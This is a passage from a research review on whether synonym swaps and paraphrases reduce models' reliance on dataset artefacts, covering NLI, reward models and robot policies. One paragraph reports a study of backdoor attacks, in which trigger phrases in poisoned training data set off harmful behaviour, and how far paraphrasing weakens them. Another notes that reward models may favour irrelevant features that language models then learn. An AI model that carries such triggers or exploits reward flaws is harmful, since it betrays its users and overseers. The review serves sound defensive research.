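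A network can also learn from the labels alone that expressions are interchangeable. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied artificial tasks in which every feature has several interchangeable versions, called synonyms. They point out that expressions with the same label frequencies are likely to be synonyms, and they found that deep networks learned to treat such expressions alike. Synonym randomisation gives every synonym in a group the same label frequencies, so it may help a network identify the group.

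However, more synonyms also make the task harder to learn. The networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained needed about n_c × m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels at which features combine. With three levels, doubling the number of synonyms multiplies the required data by eight. Real sentences are less neatly structured, but the result suggests that randomisation could slow down a network that hasn't already learned the synonyms.

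Synonym randomisation might therefore reduce a model's reliance on an artefact in practice even when it removes no information, much as moving the spurious mark did in the image experiments by Shen and colleagues. But swapping "nobody" and "no one" should help less if a pretrained language model already represents them similarly.

Consistency under synonym swaps also does not show that the artefact is gone. A classifier that labels every hypothesis containing "nobody" or "no one" as a contradiction would score perfectly on a test of robustness to swaps between the two, because its answer would never change. In Eisenstein's terms, its answers are invariant to the choice of word, but the presence of either expression is still informative about the label.

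### How swaps can add artefacts

If synonyms are chosen without regard to the label, substitution can't add information about the label, but it can make existing information easier for a model to use. Automatic replacement sometimes produces odd phrases, such as "the backward road of life". If a program rewrites only the phrases that an audit has linked to the neutral label, most of the odd phrases will end up in neutral examples. A model could then learn to associate awkward wording with the neutral label, without having to recognise the original group of phrases.

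Swapping synonyms at different rates for different labels is more serious, because it can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a common word occurs 1,000 times with each of the three labels, and its rare synonym never occurs. A program replaces the common word in 50% of the neutral examples and 10% of the others. The rare word now occurs 500 times in neutral examples and 200 times elsewhere, so 71% of its uses are neutral. The common word now has 500 neutral uses out of 2,300, or 22%, so both words help predict the label.

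This can happen even if nobody intends to treat the labels differently. Researchers may create extra rewritten examples only for a label that is rare in their data. They may also discard rewrites that no longer fit their label, which happens more often with some labels than others. For example, a slightly inaccurate synonym may mean that a sentence is no longer entailed, while a neutral sentence with the same change stays neutral. Fewer rewritten entailments would then be kept, and the unusual synonyms would become associated with the other labels.

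Edits can also differ in quality. Matton and colleagues note that changing a text to one value of a shortcut may need only a small, natural substitution, while changing it to another may need a longer or less fluent rewrite. In their method, this can distort the weights given to the different versions. In a training set, these differences in length and fluency could become new clues to a label if one kind of rewrite were more common with it. Researchers using synonym randomisation should therefore record how often the program changes examples with each label, and repeat the audit of words, phrases and lengths on the rewritten data.

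## What have synonym swaps and paraphrases achieved on text datasets?

Rewording training data can make a model more accurate on the same kind of test data, more consistent when the input is reworded, or less reliant on an artefact. Most studies measure accuracy or consistency, but only lower reliance shows that rewording is a remedy for artefacts. A model that relies on an artefact can still score well on ordinary test data and answer consistently when the wording changes.

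### Accuracy on small datasets

Wei and Zou tested EDA, a method that swaps synonyms and also inserts, deletes and reorders words. Their five classification tasks included sorting reviews by sentiment and questions by type, and they used two kinds of neural network that were common before large pretrained language models. EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with all the training data.

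Synonym replacement on its own helped when it changed a small share of the words but hurt when it changed many, probably because the sentences no longer meant the same thing. To check whether the labels still fit, Wei and Zou fed rewritten sentences to a network trained on the originals and found that its internal representations of the two versions were similar. This is weak evidence, since a network that relied on a stock phrase that survived the rewriting would also represent the two versions similarly.

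Wei and Zou did not measure any artefact, so their results can't show whether synonym replacement removes one. They also expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, cite Longpre and colleagues' finding that many such methods bring no gain with large pretrained models, which already respond similarly to different wordings.

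### Steadier reward models

Much of the recent work on steadiness concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train language models or to choose the best of several answers. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with an irrelevant feature, language models trained with it may learn to produce that feature.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered items from the RewardBench benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Accuracy is the share of items for which the model scores the better response higher, so guessing gives 50%. The 28 alterations include paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code, none of which should change which response is better. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the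 ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea."

RewardBench's mathematics items contain an artefact. The better response always uses a typesetting command to box its final answer, while the worse response always puts it under the heading "Answer". In one problem about an angle of a triangle drawn in a circle, the correct response boxes 76° and the wrong one gives 90° under the heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning or the answers, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

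This is good evidence that the model relied on the format, though 73% is still well above guessing, so it must have used other information too. The swap reverses the clue instead of removing it, and a model would probably lose less accuracy if both responses used the same format. The artefact is in the test items, so the result doesn't show where the models learned to prefer boxes. An ordinary paraphrase that kept the box would not have revealed the preference.

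Wu and colleagues then tried to train a steadier reward model. Their training data consisted of conversations with ratings, and a language model paraphrased every response. Let R(x, y) be the model's score for response y to prompt x, s the correct score, and y′ the paraphrase. They compared three training losses, each averaged over the data:

- Ordinary training: (R(x, y) − s)²
- Paraphrases as extra data: (R(x, y) − s)² + (R(x, y′) − s)²
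- A penalty on score differences: (R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))², with α = 10

| Items | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alterations | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Extra data | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
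| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Extra data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The model trained with the penalty had the smallest drop in accuracy in every category, but also the lowest accuracy on the original items, which left less room for a drop. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on the altered items and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, more than half of the reduction came from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate on both the original and the altered items.

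Wu and colleagues reply that scores on the original items may reflect overfitting, and that accuracy on the altered items is therefore the better guide to quality. On the altered items, the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it by 2 in Safety. They also used the reward models to choose a language model's responses or to train the language model. Another language model picked the responses produced with the penalty-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

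Training on paraphrases also made the model steadier under very different alterations, but it did not always help with paraphrases themselves. With the penalty, the drop on paraphrased items shrank from 6.6 to 6.4 points on Chat Hard but grew from 4.9 to 5.5 on Reasoning. The penalty may therefore work partly by making scores less sensitive in general.

None of this shows that the model relied less on the answer format. If a response and its paraphrase both end in a box, a model that rewards boxes gives both the same bonus. The bonus then adds nothing to the difference between their scores, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. The Reasoning results are also inconclusive because they combine the format swap with other changes to mathematics and code.

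*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark of 24 reward models, measures consistency separately from accuracy. Each prompt comes in three wordings and has four candidate responses, one of which suits it. A model counts as consistent on an item if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings, even if the order is wrong. The best model put the right response first only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

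### Synonym swaps in SNLI

A direct test would reword a training set known to contain artefacts and compare partial-input accuracy or accuracy on hard examples before and after. Such tests are very rare. The closest is *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023), which used ELECTRA-Small and SNLI. Nguyen rewrote words in the hypotheses with five automatic methods, added the results to the original data, and trained one model on hypotheses alone and another on premises and hypotheses together.

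| Rewriting method | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.37% | 88.32% |
| Synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database | 69.59% | 88.98% |
| Synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database | 69.24% | 88.84% |
| Random changes of letters | 69.29% | 88.74% |
| Words chosen by frequency statistics | 68.81% | 88.56% |
| Words with similar vectors (word2vec) | 68.23% | 88.62% |

Synonyms made almost no difference to the hypothesis-only score. SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, so chance can easily move a score by half a point, and Nguyen gives only one score for each method. The PPDB synonyms raised accuracy the most when the model saw both sentences, so they would seem the best method by that measure alone, but they also had the highest hypothesis-only score of all.

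Word2vec produced the largest reduction, 1.14 points. Its vectors place both synonyms and opposites close together. Replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" would weaken the link between "outdoors" and entailment, but would also make many labels wrong. The methods that best preserve meaning did the least to remove artefacts, as expected from the limit on synonym groups.

However, Nguyen's design was not a strong test of synonym randomisation. The original sentences stayed in the training data, so most of the old clues were still available. The program also chose words without regard to their link with a label, although Nguyen had identified some suspicious ones. For instance, when "sitting" was the main verb, 54% of hypotheses were contradictions. Nguyen suggests targeting such words in future. Nguyen did not test on hard examples, so the study doesn't show whether the model given both sentences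 came to rely less on artefacts.

### Translation and changes of grammar

Paraphrasing can alter an artefact that depends on both sentences in a pair, such as the words that a premise and hypothesis share. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) translated the whole MultiNLI training set into Finnish or Spanish and back into English. They replaced the original sentences with the new ones, so the training set stayed the same size. They translated each premise and hypothesis separately, so a word that the two had shared could come back as two different words.

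They then ran stress tests, which check particular skills and weaknesses. The overlap and negation tests add an empty phrase that should not affect the label, such as "and false is not true". The table shows accuracy for RoBERTa and for XLM-R, a similar model trained on 100 languages, with Finnish as the intermediate language.

| Stress test | RoBERTa, original data | RoBERTa, translated data | XLM-R, original data | XLM-R, translated data |
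|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 64.9% | 80.6% | 67.3% | 76.7% |
| Negation | 59.1% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| Antonyms | 72.9% | 56.6% | 78.4% | 60.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 65.7% | 57.2% | 56.8% | 51.7% |

This is the best evidence that rewording a whole training set can reduce reliance on a superficial pattern. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower overlap between the translated sentences, which is plausible. But the models also got much worse at recognising opposites. They may have learned from translation errors to tolerate small differences in meaning, and sentences with opposite meanings often differ by only one word. On ordinary English test data, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%, so that test alone would not reveal the gain or the loss.

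The translated training data also raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3% on translated test sets, but brought no clear gain on untranslated ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the training text resemble the test text. The stress tests also do not show whether a classifier could still guess labels from the translated hypotheses alone.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, changed grammar instead of vocabulary. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 examples to the 297,000 in MultiNLI and tested BERT on pairs from HANS whose shared words wrongly suggest entailment. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" does not entail "The actor saw the lawyer." Without the additions, BERT labelled 28% of these pairs correctly.

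Putting the hypothesis into the passive voice, with the premise and label unchanged, gave accuracies of 23%, 35% and 54% as the number of added examples grew. Pairing a sentence with its own passive, labelled as an entailment, gave 30%, 20% and 29%. This did not help because such pairs share nearly all their words and are further examples of the pattern that misleads the model. Scrambled sentences with random labels gave 26%, 19% and 35%. Only the 54% passive result is clearly better than these, and guessing would give 50%. Exchanging the subject and object, which usually changes the label, reached 73%.

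### Rewriting the feature itself

Rewriting a text without changing its label can work well if the rewrite changes the spurious feature. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) studied clinical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to associate a caregiver's writing style with a diagnosis. It then does worse at another hospital, where other people write the notes.

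Their remedy is to estimate how every caregiver would have written every note. If each note appears once in each of K caregivers' styles, always with the same diagnosis, then every style has the same mixture of diagnoses. This means p(y | style) = p(y), so knowing the style alone doesn't help predict the label. Synonym randomisation doesn't have this effect, because it draws each replacement from the same group as the original.

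Rewriting a note in another caregiver's style requires facts from outside the note. If one caregiver always records blood pressure and another seldom does, a program that imitates the first might invent readings for the second's patients. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medication and laboratory results. In their main clinical tests, they used the changes seen in matched patients to adjust each note's numerical representation instead of generating new text. On notes from other hospitals, this raised both precision (the share of detected conditions that were correct) and recall (the share of actual conditions detected) by at least 7 percentage points. Asking a language model for more examples, without matching, helped less than every method designed for use at new hospitals.

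They did rewrite text in an experiment with restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating, and a language model then rewrote each review to resemble a similar one that differed in whether it mentioned food. Accuracy where the correlation no longer held was:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reviews | 64% |
| Additional reviews from a language model, without matching | 62% |
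| Original reviews, weighted to offset the correlation | 68% |
| Original reviews and matched rewrites | 75% |

On reviews without the planted correlation, the matched rewrites made almost no difference (84%, compared with 85%). The result is encouraging, but Feder and colleagues knew which feature to change because they had created the correlation. SNLI, by contrast, has many small clues that nobody has fully listed.

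Removing an exact phrase can be enough if the phrase itself is the problem. The language model Tülu 3 adds the sentence "I hope it is correct" to some mathematical answers, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this sentence to part of the model's training data. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never produced it. When the data contained versions with and without the phrase, the model's use of it varied with the mixture. This test measured whether a model repeats a phrase, not whether it uses the phrase to guess a label.

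### What paraphrasing leaves behind

In a backdoor attack, some training examples pair a trigger phrase with harmful behaviour, so that the phrase later sets off that behaviour. These phrases should be the easiest for a paraphrase to remove, since they usually add nothing to the meaning. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a language model to rewrite such data before training. Averaged over five attacks and four models, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without rewriting. An ordinary paraphrase lowered this to 41.0%, still more than half the original rate, and showing the rewriter similar harmless examples lowered it to 30.7%.

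Writing style survives paraphrasing even better. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response, with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another language model had rephrased or translated the responses. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) found that detectors based on writing style still recognised machine-written text after ordinary paraphrasing. A chatbot's response is much longer than an SNLI hypothesis and gives a classifier far more evidence, so the same figures would not apply to SNLI. Even so, these results make it unlikely that a general paraphrase removes every clue to how a text was written.

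Language models also add their own stylistic habits to the text they rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined 2,700 rewrites of personal stories by three models. When asked only to improve the text, all three changed 13 features of style in the same direction, for example by using fewer contractions and less first person. Asking for a paraphrase might have milder effects, but the result is clearly not a random draw from the possible wordings. Proebsting and Poliak found a similar overlap between models in NLI hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's. If researchers paraphrased some labels more often than others, these shared habits could become new artefacts.

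### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have replaced the suspicious phrases in an NLI training set with random synonyms and then measured both the remaining artefacts and the model's reliance on them. Nguyen measured hypothesis-only accuracy but kept the original sentences. Artetxe and colleagues replaced the sentences but tested reliance on only a few patterns. The earlier study of 7,782 human rewordings changed test problems, not training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also note that nearly all work on altered NLI input predates language models trained to follow instructions.

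The missing experiment would need no new technology. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Make several versions of SNLI, all the same size. One would stay unchanged, one would have synonym swaps only in phrases with a strong link to a label, one would have equally many swaps in other words, and one would consist of full paraphrases.
2. Have people check a sample from each version without seeing the labels, and report separately for each label how many pairs still fit.
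3. Train a new hypothesis-only classifier on each version and test it on held-out examples rewritten in the same way. This measures the artefacts that remain in the data.
4. Train a model with both sentences on each version. Test it on the original Hard examples and on pairs whose premises people have edited to change the label. This measures reliance.
5. Repeat the training several times, because results on tests such as HANS vary considerably between runs.

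Both measurements are necessary because, as Gururangan and colleagues warn, Hard examples may contain artefacts too, so a better score on them is not conclusive by itself. If the hypothesis-only score stayed the same but the full model did better on the Hard and edited examples, swapping synonyms would have made the artefacts harder to use without removing them. If the hypothesis-only score fell along with the share of labels that people confirmed, the swaps might simply have damaged the data. The version that swaps other words would show whether targeting stock phrases matters or any added variety has the same effect.

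## What have synonym swaps and paraphrases achieved on multimodal datasets?

Some multimodal datasets have used random synonyms from the start. CLEVR, which Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues released in 2017, asks questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. A program fills in a template for each question and draws some of the words from sets of synonyms, so a sphere may also be a "ball" and a metal object may be "shiny". To stop models from guessing, Johnson and colleagues rejected questions until the answers to each type of question were about equally common, rather than relying on the synonyms.

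In a second paper that year, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, they had Mechanical Turk workers write questions about CLEVR's pictures. A model that answered about 95% of the template questions correctly was right on only 54% of the workers' questions, or 67% after further training on such questions. Some of the workers' questions required concepts that the templates lack, so new wording explains only part of the gap. Even so, a model can do very well on questions with randomised synonyms and still handle people's own wording poorly.

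### What rewording costs a robot

The usual training data for LIBERO, the benchmark of simulated robot tasks, has even less variety, with one fixed instruction per task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters. On the Spatial suite, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the original instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases. Swapping individual words lowered the success rate by 14.8 percentage points, typing errors and odd capitals lowered it by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, but leaving these out did not significantly change the drop in success.

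The LIBERO-Para benchmark contains 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions in the Goal suite. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) compiles other researchers' results and adds those of its own policy, also called CoBoVLA.

| Policy | Original Goal instructions | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| CoBoVLA | 91.4% | 81.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| ParaVLA | 92.0% | 72.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 97.6% | 71.4% |
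| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% |

The test conditions differed, so small gaps between policies mean little. But five policies that scored almost the same on the original instructions ranged from 46% to 76% on the rewordings. ParaVLA did better than most of these policies without training on paraphrases, because its design separates the meaning of the instruction from the camera images.

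### Training on paraphrases

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, tested something close to synonym randomisation. They prepared 20 paraphrases for each of LIBERO's 40 instructions. Many were synonym swaps, such as "grab" for "pick up" or "cooktop" for "stove", and others added polite phrases such as "could you". During training, they replaced the instruction with a random paraphrase 80% of the time, so the original wording was still about five times as common as any single paraphrase.

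Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without the paraphrases and compared the two on the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-Plus, which changes one aspect of a task at a time. Without paraphrases, success on reworded instructions fell from 86.9% to 74.6%. The other six scores, for changes such as lighting, camera position and the robot's starting pose, moved by less than a percentage point. Each score comes from roughly 340 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain a 12.3-point drop on a single set of trained policies. However, they trained each version only once, and a second run might give a larger or smaller difference.

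Li and colleagues checked whether the benefit comes from the paraphrases or just from more training. They trained one copy of OpenVLA further on its Spatial demonstrations with 210 paraphrased instructions, and trained another copy by the same amount with the original ten instructions.

| Extra training | Original instructions | Paraphrases used in training | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
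| Original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The paraphrases removed nearly all of the performance drop caused by rewording, while extra training alone removed almost none of it. On the Goal suite, the paraphrases also reduced the drop, from 36.8 to 4.0 points. However, the new paraphrases were all written by a language model and were fairly mild, mostly adding polite or filler phrases. People's own wording can be a harder test, as the CLEVR results showed.

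Paraphrase training helped SmolVLA, a smaller policy, much less. Arora and colleagues trained it further on the Goal demonstrations, replacing 80% of the instructions with paraphrases from a collection of 27,222. Its success rate on a sample of 200 LIBERO-Para instructions rose from 8% to 36.5%, but its success rate on the original instructions fell from 83% to 67%. LIBERO-Para may be a harder test because it also renames objects, whereas Li and colleagues told their language model to preserve every object reference.

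CoBoVLA used the same paraphrases but scored 78.5% on the same sample. In this policy, a text encoder turns the instruction into a few discrete codes, and the parts that control the robot receive only those codes. Arora and colleagues trained the encoder to give every paraphrase of an instruction the same codes. This extends the earlier idea of using one code per synonym group to whole sentences. If two wordings produce the same codes, the difference between them can't affect the robot's movements.

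The encoder produced the expected codes for 84.5% of the LIBERO-Para instructions, and the robot then succeeded 91.0% of the time, about as often as with the original wording. When the encoder produced other codes, the robot succeeded only 27.2% of the time. For example, when "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in an instruction to put a bowl on top of the cabinet, the encoder usually chose the codes for putting the bowl on a plate.

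CoBoVLA is also less robust than its benchmark score suggests. Some copies of LIBERO contain slightly different instructions for five of the Goal tasks, such as "open the middle layer of the drawer". CoBoVLA succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts with these instructions and 46 of 50 with the usual wording.

### Relabelling existing recordings

Researchers can also have a vision-language model write new instructions for existing recordings. Fang and colleagues rewrote the instructions in two robot datasets to make them more varied and accurate, but variety alone isn't evidence that robots follow instructions better. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) also measured task success in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*. Their program cut each LIBERO recording into shorter steps, such as grasping a mug and then lifting it, and labelled each step. In one version of the data,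 it also reworded the labels using details from the picture, such as an object's size or position.

They trained two policies, Octo and π₀-FAST, on each version and tested them on reworded instructions for familiar tasks. The table shows success on single-goal tasks, with standard errors.

| Training data | Octo | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 82% ± 2 | 47% ± 20 |
| With labelled steps | 76% ± 17 | 77% ± 7 |
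| With labelled steps and varied wording | 91% ± 6 | 67% ± 14 |

Varied wording raised Octo's score by 15 points and lowered π₀-FAST's by 10, but the standard errors are too large for either change to be convincing. Kuramshin and colleagues report better instruction following, but they compare the third row with the first, so their comparison combines the effects of cutting the recordings and varying the wording.

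### Choosing the right bowl and finishing the task

A reworded instruction can make a robot fail by sending it to the wrong object or by disrupting its movements, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between them. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, separated these effects in a policy called GR00T N1.7. They used two Spatial tasks set in the same scene, with one bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet. Only the landmark named in the instruction shows which bowl to pick up. They replaced the landmark's name with synonyms absent from the policy's LIBERO training, such as "dresser" for the cabinet, or with made-up words.

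| Instruction | Approached the named bowl | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stove, original word | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Stove, synonyms | 237 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Stove, made-up words | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Cabinet, original words | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Cabinet, synonyms | 223 of 250 | 169 of 250 |
| Cabinet, made-up words | 4 of 150 | 2 of 150 |

The policy evidently used the meaning of the synonyms, since it almost never went to the right bowl when given made-up words. But it completed the cabinet task only 67.6% of the time with synonyms. In 54 of the 81 failures it approached the correct bowl, and it never went to the other one. The wording affected how well the robot moved even after it found the right object.

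Kurihara and Sunamoto then gave the policy further training with more varied landmark names. For the cabinet they added one alternative, "chest of drawers", and they also varied the landmarks in two other tasks. The completion rate with four cabinet synonyms that this training didn't include rose to between 98.5% and 100% in three training runs. It was 61.5% to 65% after the same training with the original instructions, and 64.7% to 69.5% when the verbs varied instead. Varied wording in training seems to help only if it covers the kind of word that will change later.

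A possible side effect of this training is that the policy tended to drift towards the cabinet when the instruction contained a made-up word. This drift can't account for the whole gain, because the policy completed the cabinet task in at most 15 of 50 attempts with made-up words.

The results for the two bowls may not apply to other tasks either. In another Spatial task, where the landmark is a ramekin, the policy succeeded with 12.8% of instructions containing a synonym but 70.9% of those containing a made-up word.

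### Reward models for robots

Vision-language models can also act as reward models for robots, scoring how well a recorded attempt achieved its goal. Rewording the goal shouldn't change the score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased goals. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a recording has a crossing if one wording of its goal gets a 1 or 2 and another gets a 4 or 5. The table shows the share of recordings with a crossing.

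| Reward model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as outcome, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained for equal scores | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Jeung and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they wrote five more versions of each goal and averaged the scores. This reduced crossings and errors in all five models they tested, but some crossings remained.

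Li and colleagues explain why averaging can fail, using a formula for robot actions that applies equally to scores. Suppose that wording k adds a consistent error b_k and a random error ε_k, and that the random errors are independent and average zero. The expected squared error of the average over K wordings is then

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖².

The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first shrinks only if the consistent errors cancel out. They didn't cancel for OpenVLA. Li and colleagues had it generate an action for each of three paraphrases at every step, then carry out the action closest to the other two. It succeeded 53.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than with a single paraphrase and far below the 85.6% with the original instructions.

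The other remedy for reward models was training. Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the correct score, with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases:

loss = prediction loss + λ × variance.

Crossings fell in every column of the table, from 20.0% to 5.7% in the hardest one. The model's average error also fell from about 1 point to between 0.2 and 0.4.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The large fall in error shows that the model also learned to judge robot recordings, and Jeung and colleagues don't compare it with a model trained on the same data without the penalty. RoboReward-4B, an existing model trained to score robot recordings, already had few crossings, and fewer than the penalised model when only synonyms changed. The *reWordBench* experiments on text compared models trained with and without a penalty of this kind, so they are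 better evidence that it makes scores steadier.

### When the instruction conflicts with the scene

A policy that ignored its instructions would pass any test of rewording. To rule this out, Li and colleagues gave policies the instruction for another task in the same suite but still scored them on the scene's original task. If c is the success rate with the correct instruction and w the rate with the wrong one, the share of success that depends on the instruction is

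(c − w) / c.

This is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that could have inferred the task from the scene.

For OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, the share was 2% on Object and 100% on Goal. On Object, it still fetched the right item in 96% of attempts when the instruction named a different one. Paraphrases had no detectable effect on Object but lowered its score by 10.4 points on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. A robot can therefore be robust to rewording either because it understands different wordings or because it ignores the instruction.

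The CoTinyVLA comparison with and without paraphrases used the Spatial suite, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 74% of the time even with the wrong instruction. The 12.3-point gain could therefore come from better handling of new wordings or from greater reliance on the scene. CoTinyVLA's 83.7% on reworded Goal instructions is better evidence that it uses language, although Lee and colleagues didn't measure how much the paraphrases contributed to that score.

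Paraphrase training did not make OpenVLA ignore its instructions. When given the wrong instruction, OpenVLA succeeded 2.4% of the time on the Spatial suite before the training and 2.8% after it, and its success on Goal was zero. OpenVLA already depended on the instruction for at least 97% of its success in every suite, including those where the scene reveals the task, so the result shows that paraphrases can preserve reliance on language but does not show that they can create it.

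Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, examined how a policy's reliance on instructions depends on its training scenes. Their policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified it. In scenes where the layout had always indicated one task in training, it never followed an instruction to do something else. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so learning to follow instructions in one kind did not carry over to the other.

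The effect was weaker in π₀.₅, which followed the conflicting instruction in 28% of those trials, completed neither task in 42% and did only the usual task in the remaining 30%. Xie and Alanwar also found the reverse effect. When they trained a policy further with a visual tag that identified the task, the policy never learned to use the tag because the instruction was already sufficient.

The relabelled recordings allow new wording and new tasks to be compared more directly. Kuramshin and colleagues tested policies on familiar instructions in scenes that had never appeared with them, so repeating a scene's usual task would fail. On tasks with a single goal, Octo's success rose from 7% to 27% after training on the labelled steps, which gave each scene more instructions with different movements. Adding varied wording brought no further gain (about 22%). π₀-FAST scored 28%, 31% and 34% in the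 same three conditions, with standard errors of 16 to 20 points. These results fit the entropy bound's prediction that several tasks in one scene matter more than several wordings of one task, but they are too uncertain to confirm it.

A more decisive test would start with a policy that ignores its instructions. Researchers could train OpenVLA-OFT on paraphrases of the Object instructions and then ask it for a different item in the same scene. Li and colleagues trained it on paraphrases only for Goal, where it already depended completely on the instruction.

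## Do rebalancing, filtering and label-changing edits work better?

Synonym swaps and paraphrases keep every label, whereas other repairs change the mix of labels that appear with a phrase. Researchers can add, delete or reweight examples, or edit them so that a different label becomes correct. They can also leave the data alone and change how the model learns. These methods often improve the balance of words and labels in the data, but trained models have usually changed less.

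### Adding counter-examples

The simplest repair is to add examples in which the clue points to the wrong label. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested this on MultiNLI with an older kind of network that encodes each sentence separately. One target was the link between contradiction and words such as "not", "never" and "any". They built a test set in which only half the pairs with such words were contradictions. A model that relies on the words does badly on the other half, where accuracy was 45.7% before any repair.

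They tried adding two kinds of pairs to the training data. The first were copies of real training pairs that contained one of the words but were not contradictions. The second were synthetic pairs, made by appending a meaningless phrase such as "and false is not true" to a hypothesis and keeping the label. Another test set contained hypotheses altered in the same way. The last row of the table shows a change to the model instead of the data.

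| Repair | MultiNLI overall | Real pairs, clue misleads | Altered pairs, clue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| 20,000 repeated real pairs | 69.2% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| 50,000 repeated real pairs | 69.1% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| 20,000 synthetic pairs | 70.0% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| 50,000 synthetic pairs | 69.7% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Bag-of-words component | 68.4% | 56.3% | 48.0% |

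Repeating real pairs raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points, a small gain given that the unrepaired model's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between training runs. More copies didn't help, probably because they add no new sentences. The synthetic pairs mainly taught the model to ignore the appended phrases. Adding 500 of them raised accuracy on the altered pairs to 65.8% but made no difference on the real pairs. A repair can therefore look successful on a test built the same way as the repair.

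### Changing the model

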